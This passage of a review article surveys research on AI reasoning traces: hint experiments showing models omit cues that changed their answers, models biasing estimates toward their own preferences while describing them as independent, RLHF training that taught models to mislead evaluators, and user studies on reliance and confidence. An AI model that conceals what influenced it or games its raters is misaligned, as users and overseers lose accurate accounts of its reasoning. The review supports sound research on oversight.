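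Checking these derivations line by line might not expose the fault, because the calculations can be correct but answer a different question or rely on a condition that doesn't hold. The reader has to compare the derivation with the question and know when each borrowed result applies. Derivations can also leave out steps. *PHYRD* (2026), a test of reproducing and extending physics research, classified the errors of five models. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reproduce known results, 20 of its 31 errors were omissions of a required result or argument. Later experiments have tested how well people notice this kind of flaw. Of the 54 errors made by Kimi K2.6, an older open-weight model, 48 were conceptual or calculation mistakes.

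These results don't show how far the rate of wrong steps has fallen. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, as did Ansari and colleagues, whereas Gupta and colleagues counted errors anywhere in a conversation. The answers in *TheoPhysEval* are numbers that a model could not easily guess, so a correct answer suggests that most of the work behind it was correct too, though some of the displayed steps could still be wrong.

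### The hint experiment

Testing faithfulness is harder, because nobody can simply read off what led a model to its answer. Researchers get around this by changing the input and watching what happens. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the same question with an added cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the cue very probably caused the switch. Finally, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. The result is a rate:

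faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all switches to the cued option

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their cues included suggested answers and worked examples in which the right option always appeared in the same position. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. In 2025 an Anthropic team led by Yanda Chen applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning traces tended to be longer than faithful ones.

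*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The models switched to the cued option 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. Models acknowledged a cue most often (79.4%) when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and least often (35.5%) when it was presented as their own choice in an earlier conversation.

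These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. Keyword matching combined with three other judges put the overall rate at 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the Anthropic team's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The experiment therefore shows that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but it does not give a dependable rate for everyday use.

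Users who see only the final answer and its explanation learn even less. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched traces and visible answers separately for words related to the cue. Among 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the cue, such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4%, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the cue in its answers, but did so in 93% of its traces. Words such as "pattern" or "source" can appear for other reasons, but chance matches are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A product that hides the trace may therefore hide the only text that mentions the cue's influence, unless its summary of the trace includes that part.

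### Influences on advice

The hint experiment has become less informative because recent models often ignore the hints. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models' own preferences influence their answers. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. The researchers then switch which side triggers the donation and compare the estimates.

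Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one example, the estimate had to be at or below 40 million for the good cause to benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, mainly by reducing its guess at the number of spots per giraffe. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest and independent of the bet. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by contrast, wrote that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause.

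The same thing happened with more practical questions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias in this test. Betley and colleagues caution against ranking models by these results, because they developed the tests mainly on Claude models. A model may also show no bias only because it has no preference between the outcomes. Many of the biases were small.

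Careful readers are less likely to detect the bias here than in the hint experiment. The hint points to a wrong option, so any reasoning that supports that option must contain a false step or a gap, which a sufficiently expert reader could find. In the giraffe example, 300 and 450 spots per animal are both defensible guesses, so each step looks reasonable even though bias affected which one the model chose.

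A student needs soundness more than faithfulness, because the steps must be true and the method must work on the next problem. A faithful record of a mistaken method could harm the student, who might learn the mistake. An investor or a manager needs both properties when the conclusion rests on estimates or on a selection of evidence that they cannot check. For example, the studies a model cites about job satisfaction may all be real, even though the employer's name influenced which ones it chose.

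### Training for approval and training for checkability

Companies train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 70%. Training could raise this to 80% by making the model right three-quarters of the time. The reward would rise just as much if accuracy stayed the same and the wrong answers became convincing enough that raters approved 70% of them.

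In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that after training on approval, their models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators working under a time limit approved wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming tasks. Without being instructed to mislead, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

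In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that people could easily check. A large model solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model learned to judge whether the solutions were correct. In some rounds the large model was rewarded for correct solutions that the small one accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that fooled it. Repeated exposure to new deceptive solutions made the small model harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the large model's helpful solutions and less accurate at judging its deceptive ones. Rewarding correctness alone produced more right answers, but people found those solutions harder to check.

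Developers have trained later reasoning models largely by rewarding right answers, which does not directly encourage readable or complete traces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way without first showing it example solutions, wrote traces that mixed languages and were hard to follow. The Anthropic team found that such training made Claude's reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When the team let models earn reward by exploiting a hint, the models learned to use it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young suggests, but has not tested, that rewarding answers may also explain why models mention a cue in the trace but omit it from the answer, where it might look suspicious.

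## Experiments on which answers people accept

Researchers have tested whether displayed reasoning helps lay users judge answers by comparing responses to an answer alone with responses to the same answer plus reasoning. The tests have used trivia questions, exam problems, hiring decisions and news headlines. Reasoning usually made people more likely to accept an answer, but it is less clear whether it also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

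### Trivia questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The researchers didn't tell participants how often Theta was right. The replies gave the answer alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Every participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers produced the one-paragraph explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, so the explanations were written after the answer was chosen.

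| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Averaged over replies with and without sources, explanations raised participants' agreement with the model by about 9 percentage points when it was right and 7 when it was wrong. They mostly made participants more willing to accept any answer, and had little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 21.8% of the time if they saw only its answer and 17.2% if they also saw an explanation. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, because explanations helped more when the model was right than they hurt when it was wrong.

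In the first row of the table, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already believed. Much of the 78.2% agreement would therefore have occurred without Theta, so the figure overstates how much people relied on the model.

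Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When shown only the answer, participants wanted to ask one about 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to 28%. Participants did not spend significantly longer on questions that came with an explanation, even though they had an extra paragraph to read. Either many of them skimmed it, or reading it replaced thinking they would otherwise have done.

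The design may exaggerate the effect because each participant saw answers both with and without explanations, so a missing explanation could look like a warning. In the closing questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Users of a product that never explains its answers would not see this contrast.

### Exam problems

Palod and colleagues avoided that contrast by showing each display to a separate group of 25 people. The participants, who were secondary-school graduates, judged answers to entrance-examination problems. Half of the answers were correct, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group saw one of five displays: the answer alone, the full trace from DeepSeek R1, a short summary of that trace, an after-the-fact argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer.

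| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. This does not fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because a trace that persuaded without informing should have raised both about equally. The paper's precision and recall figures imply slightly different rates but the same pattern. By those figures, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% with the answer alone to 76% with the trace,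 and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 53% to 55%. The phrase fits the one-sided argument a little better, since that display produced the most over-reliance, but it still raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8.

The paper also describes the two-sided arguments as the only display that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but its figures show that the summary did both too, by smaller margins. The two-sided arguments and the full trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Readers of the trace accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% both for readers of the two-sided arguments and for people who saw only the answer.

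False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when participants saw only the answer. This contradicts the paper's statement that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the answer-only condition to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, since people who accept answers at random from a model that is right half the time will have false trust of 50%. But it also implies that the displays gave these participants some basis for judging the answers.

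The study is too small to show whether the trace was informative. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. A rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 27 points for the trace's effect on acceptance of right answers, and −14 to 14 points for wrong answers. The trace appeared to increase sensitivity by about 15 points, with an interval from −4 to 34.

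Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said it had for 56.5% of the traces and 83% of the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written those arguments after the answer was fixed. People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they did not. The published figures imply that the answer was right about 55% of the time when people found the trace helpful and 44% of the time when they didn't. Participants therefore relied heavily on an impression that was, at best, weak evidence that the answer was right.

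### When the user knows something the model does not

The participants in that study seldom knew enough to overrule the model, but many users can overrule it because they know things about their own situation that the model has not seen. Chen and colleagues studied this case in an experiment with 752 online participants acting as hiring managers.

Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined who should be hired. Participants and the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could both study ten past decisions. In the first 20 rounds, neither participants nor the model saw the scores for personality fit. In the next 20, only participants saw them, and the researchers told them that the model could not. In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the model's recommendation, and then decided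 again. One group saw no reasoning, only the message "AI is thinking". Another saw a brief version with one line of argument, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of argument for the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final agreement, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gain between phases (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

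Participants in every group agreed less with the model once they knew it lacked a key fact, but agreement fell less among those who saw reasoning, and their accuracy improved less with the extra information. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning "crowds out" what people know.

Some of that smaller gain could reflect a higher starting point. The gain is second-phase accuracy minus first-phase accuracy, and in the first phase the model was designed to be more accurate than the participants. If the reasoning led people to follow the model more often, it would have improved their first-phase decisions and left less room to gain later.

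The agreement rates limit how much the higher starting point can explain. In the first phase, brief reasoning raised agreement by 1.3 points and extensive reasoning raised it by 2.0. Unless the reasoning also helped people reject bad recommendations, first-phase accuracy rose by at most those amounts, even if every additional agreement turned a wrong decision into a right one. The gains shrank by 2.0 and 3.2 points, so worse final decisions in the second phase must account for at least 0.7 points with brief reasoning and 1.2 with extensive reasoning. Some of the additional agreements were probably mistakes. If four in five were correct, the higher starting point would account for 0.8 and 1.2 points, and worse final decisions for 1.2 and 2.0.

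The harm therefore appears to be real but small. People who saw reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of knowing the extra fact. But by the bound above, at most about 40% of the additional agreements in the second phase were with correct recommendations. In this experiment, unlike with the exam problems, reasoning appears to have increased acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

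The figures also understate how strongly the reasoning could affect a person who disagreed with the model, because final agreement includes all the rounds in which the participant's first decision already matched the recommendation and reasoning could change nothing.

Extensive reasoning persuaded people no more than brief reasoning, contrary to the theory that people treat a larger number of arguments as a cue to agree. But the text appeared at 20 words per second, several times normal reading speed, so participants may not have read the longer version closely enough for its length to matter.

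### Explanations for false answers

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations written to support a false answer, whereas a model's wrong answers are normally accidents. The 589 participants rated news headlines from "definitely false" (1) to "definitely true" (5), received a verdict from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other also saw a reason. For an invented headline about an event held by Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, the false explanation described a nationwide bus tour and named a city on the route.

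The regression results in the team's 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, separate the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7. In both cases, the explanation's added effect was a little under half that of the verdict alone.

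Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this may be because the deceptive ones had more room to change them. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point when the AI labels it true, but down by three when the AI labels it false.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less likely to be misled by the deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, so this does not show that expertise makes people more gullible.

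The preprint also covered trivia, and one of its printed examples is mislabeled. It labels the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The main results do not depend on this item, but it shows how easily a plausible explanation can get past people who are checking for errors.

The explanations came from GPT-3, a model from 2020. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested several much newer models, instructing them to argue for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models changed average belief substantially in both directions. Arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage on average, although it produced more large changes of mind.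 Correcting the false arguments afterwards reversed their effect. No participants saw an answer without arguments, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of adding them, but it suggests that the earlier result was not limited to an old model.

Explanations can also mislead people when they aren't intended to deceive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), participants judged claims that other people had written to be misleading. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read Wikipedia passages and explained whether each claim was true. Participants were right 74% of the time with these explanations and 59% without help. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, participants who saw its explanations were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those without help.

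People without help didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, so comparing them with people who read its explanations measures the combined effect of the answer and the explanation. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted all its answers. People who read the Wikipedia passages instead were about as accurate as those who read the explanations, but took two and a half times as long.

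### Signs of error that readers notice

Readers reject some bad reasoning, mainly when the fault is visible in the text. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 83.3% of the wrong replies with consistent explanations. The questions themselves could explain some of that gap, because only three had self-contradictory explanations and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random.

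In the study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the main clue for participants who recognized that ChatGPT's explanations were wrong. About 41% of them gave this as their reason. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false but then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

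In the news headline experiment, too, false headlines gained less belief when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. The team's own summary, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), describes the faulty explanations as unrelated to the headline. An unrelated explanation is much easier to spot than the flaws that remain in the best models' derivations, such as a sound argument applied to a case it doesn't cover.

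Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, varied the quality of the reasoning. Their 68 participants each saw six factual questions with a model's answer and reasoning. They accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was correct and 86% when it contained an error. The researchers also ended some of the reasoning with a sentence about how certain the model was, regardless of whether the reasoning was correct. Participants accepted 96% of answers when this sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed doubt. The difference between certainty and doubt was 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for an error in the reasoning.

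The 86% doesn't measure over-reliance, because an answer can be correct even when the reasoning is faulty. In the paper's printed example, the reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that Miami is not on the West Coast. People who rejected that answer because of the faulty step were under-relying on the model. The experiment shows that people notice errors in the reasoning and respond to a confident tone, but because it had no answer-only group, it can't show whether they would have judged the answers better without any reasoning.

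### Sources and opposing arguments

In the trivia experiment, sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations did not. Without an explanation, adding three source links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. When the model was wrong, participants who saw sources but no explanation gave correct answers 31.8% of the time, the highest rate among the four displays. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered this to 23.1%, slightly above the 21.8% for the answer alone.

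Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. On questions where the model was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they opened a source and 24.2% when they left the links unopened. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't take for granted.

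Sources suit these questions because a reader can look up a population figure in seconds. They would be less useful for a long derivation, because a reader couldn't check the answer against any single page. An argument against the answer might help the user there instead.

The two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%, but the study was so small that this change could easily be due to chance. In the paper's example, the model had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, none of which the model had made. Such a display might help readers who can't do the calculus, because they may still be able to tell that the objections are hypothetical.

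Si and colleagues had earlier tested the same idea by asking ChatGPT to explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. Participants' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right, because ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for falsehoods. Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue its assigned side, and participants sensibly took this as a sign that the side was weak.

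Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. By Si and colleagues' figures, two-sided explanations produce more correct judgements only when the model's accuracy is below about 60%. With the exam problems, the full trace and the two-sided arguments produce equally many correct judgements at about 50% accuracy, the level the experimenters chose. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments, though they would still accept fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments.

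### Why the results differ

Results differ partly because studies use different comparison groups. A study that compares reasoning with no help will usually find a benefit, because even a bare answer from a good model helps. The most favourable result comes from such a study, *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its 20 volunteers used a map of who trusted whom in an online network to judge how much one member trusted another. Each volunteer answered 12 questions both with and without a model's reasoning. The reasoning raised their accuracy by 29%.

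Wang and colleagues hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, so participants had to draw the conclusion themselves. The participants were new to the subject and may have learned from the reasoning how to approach the questions. Both features make the task closer to studying a worked solution than to reading a chatbot's justification of its answer. No group saw only the model's answer, so the study can't show how much of the benefit would have come from seeing the answer alone.

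Tasks also differ in how much of an explanation readers can check. Readers can at least partly follow the steps of a mathematical derivation, but they would need another source to check an explanation that cites an invented bus tour. This may be why the trace seemed to help with exam problems, while explanations of trivia and headlines mainly persuaded readers.

In the exam study, participants who said they could not solve a problem made correct judgements 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. These results hint at the opposite of what persuasion theory suggests, which is that reasoning should do most harm to people who cannot solve the problem. However, the subgroups are small, and people who claim to know an answer may differ between conditions.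 One possible reason for the pattern is that people who already know the answer need only compare it with the model's, and a long trace can create doubt. The researchers had also chosen participants who could follow solutions they could not have found themselves.

How the researchers obtained the wrong explanations may also matter. The traces in the exam study came from a model's failed attempts to solve the problem, which may have left signs in the text, such as repeated checks or abandoned approaches. The explanations for wrong trivia answers came from a model prompted to defend a given answer, and the one-sided arguments in the exam study were produced similarly. Both increased acceptance of wrong answers by four or five points, whereas the traces did not. These differences are well within sampling error, so the idea still needs testing.

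In the hiring task, the model's reasoning was sensible given the scores it had, and its errors came from a missing score. Participants could not find these errors by checking the reasoning for mistakes. They had to reject a coherent argument because of something it did not mention. People who ask a chatbot about their own job, health or family are often in the same position.

The model's accuracy shifts the break-even point, and it may also change how people behave, because those who keep seeing obvious errors learn to be suspicious. The trivia study gave participants no feedback, which would have slowed any such learning, but users of a real product eventually discover some of its mistakes.

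The smallest studies can detect only large effects. Si and colleagues had 16 people per condition. An experiment like the one on exam problems would need about 1,500 judgements of wrong answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in acceptance of wrong answers. With four wrong answers per person, that is nearly 400 people per condition, compared with the 25 that Palod and colleagues recruited.

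## Experiments on confidence and self-assessment

People who know that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask someone else, even if they can't correct it themselves. To test whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people recognize doubtful answers, researchers have asked them how well they did with the model's help and how likely they think its answers are to be right.

### Overestimation on law-school admission problems

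Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 adults in the United States ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants had to consult the model at least once per problem and could then ask it anything else. They rated their confidence after each problem and, at the end, estimated how many they had solved. The answer-only group had 187 people, the full-trace group 183 and the summary group 189.

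| | Answer-only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Mean confidence | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Sensitivity (0.5 is chance) | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

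Contrary to the researchers' predictions, neither kind of reasoning raised scores, and summaries did not make people's estimates more accurate. The summary group solved about as many problems as the answer-only group, and the full-trace group solved 0.7 fewer. All three groups beat the model, which solved five problems, but on average people thought they had solved about eight.

The paper concludes that traces, especially full ones, inflated people's confidence in their own performance. However, neither people's estimates of their performance nor their confidence ratings differed reliably between groups. The full-trace group overestimated more because its members did worse and didn't notice, which also largely explains the group's poor Brier score.

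Sensitivity here means the chance that a person was more confident on a randomly chosen problem they had solved than on one they had missed. It was only slightly better than chance and did not differ reliably between groups. Every group's average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that comes from stating 50% confidence on every problem. The published averages and spreads imply that the groups would have scored about 0.28, 0.34 and 0.30 if each person had repeated their own average confidence on every problem. Their actual scores were almost exactly the same, so adjusting confidence from problem to problem gave people almost no benefit.

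People who said they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI were more confident and overestimated their scores slightly more. Users' reports that they are careful are therefore weak evidence that they are.

The two groups that saw reasoning also rated their confidence in the model's answers. Their ratings averaged 78 and 77 out of 100, although the model was wrong half the time. The answer-only group did not give this rating, so the study can't show whether seeing reasoning raised confidence. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would also have been too confident on these problems, which were chosen to include the model's errors.

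### Possible causes of the lower scores

The design cannot show that the trace alone caused the full-trace group's lower scores. This group used gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5, which may have answered their follow-up questions better. The full-trace group also had to wait for the trace to finish before pressing a button to reveal the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped, if anything, because it gave people time to think for themselves. That is plausible, but some people may have settled on an answer from a passage midway through the trace, or tired of reading. Showing the same model's trace with and without the button would help to separate these explanations.

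In the full-trace group, 35% of participants said they mostly took their answers from the model, compared with 28% in the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's. Anyone who always followed the model would have scored five, so taking more answers from it could explain part of the full-trace group's lower score. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some asked the model to shorten it.

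The summary and answer-only groups are easier to compare, because both used GPT-5 and neither had the button. The difference in their scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.2 problems, so a large benefit from the summary is unlikely. However, the summary group also answered extra questions about the reasoning after each problem, which may have made them think about it more than ordinary users would. They took 59 minutes on average, including time spent on the extra questions, compared with 43 for the answer-only group.

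### Enjoyment, trust and overestimation

Both kinds of reasoning raised trust by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They also raised enjoyment, meaning how interesting and exciting people found the system, by about 0.6 points on a scale from −3 to +3. Fernandes and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to test whether these changes could explain the overestimation. This method estimates how much a treatment changes an intermediate factor and how strongly that factor is associated with the outcome, then multiplies the two estimates.

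Showing the full trace raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations. Among people with the same display and the same level of trust, each additional standard deviation of enjoyment was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. Multiplying these figures gives an indirect effect through enjoyment of about 0.07 standard deviations, or 0.14 problems. This is a fifth of the 0.70-problem difference in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups. The indirect effect through trust was smaller and not statistically significant. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people treated a pleasant, fluent exchange as evidence of their own performance.

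The analysis cannot prove that enjoyment raised people's estimates of their scores, because the researchers randomly assigned the display but not how much people enjoyed the task. Participants rated their enjoyment after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed the task more as a result. Some people may also rate everything generously, including themselves. And the full-trace and answer-only groups gave almost identical estimates. If enjoyment raised estimates, the full-trace group's should have been higher, unless its members partly sensed that they were doing worse.

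The evidence that enjoyment matters more than trust is weaker still. People who enjoyed the system also tended to trust it (correlation 0.65), and when the researchers analysed trust by itself, it was also associated with overestimation. With both factors in the analysis, the coefficients were 0.15 for enjoyment and 0.09 for trust, too close to tell apart in a study of this size. Enjoyment accounted for most of the summary group's additional overestimation in the analysis, but that addition was only 0.22 problems and could easily be due to chance. A better test would vary how fluently the reasoning reads while keeping its length fixed, as Fernandes and colleagues suggest.

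### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

A model may have useful information about its reliability that its explanations don't convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches users. They defined a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

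| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Sensitivity, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Sensitivity, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Sensitivity, people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

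Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when ratings are grouped by confidence. The sensitivity measure is the one Fernandes and colleagues used, applied here to the model's answers. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the ordinary explanations did little better than chance. On the exam questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

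The calibration figures probably overstate how overconfident people would be in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, including many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the chosen trivia questions but on 85% of the larger set they came from, so participants who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. Low sensitivity is harder to explain this way, because sensitivity depends on how people rank the answers rather than how high their ratings are overall.

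### Length and wording

Of the 301 participants, 179 saw modified explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty, in about nine words.

This briefest version comes close to an answer-only condition. People became more confident when the model added a short explanation, and more confident still when it added a long one. Their sensitivity did not improve, at 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people used length as a shortcut for judging accuracy, as persuasion theory predicts.

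The phrases about certainty strongly affected people's confidence at every length. But the researchers varied the phrases independently of the model's confidence, so "I am sure" could appear beside an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, this meant "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower and "I am sure" when it was above 75%. In this subset, people's calibration and sensitivity both improved for all three models, as the table shows.

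No participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the result is a simulation. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates how well the method works. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, sensitivity was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203, still better than with ordinary explanations. In another experiment, 81 people read ordinary explanations that the model had rewritten to sound more or less certain, and the pattern was the same.

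Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not improve their own answers to the exam questions, because people who recognised a doubtful answer seldom knew a better one. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording should help more when users can look the answer up.

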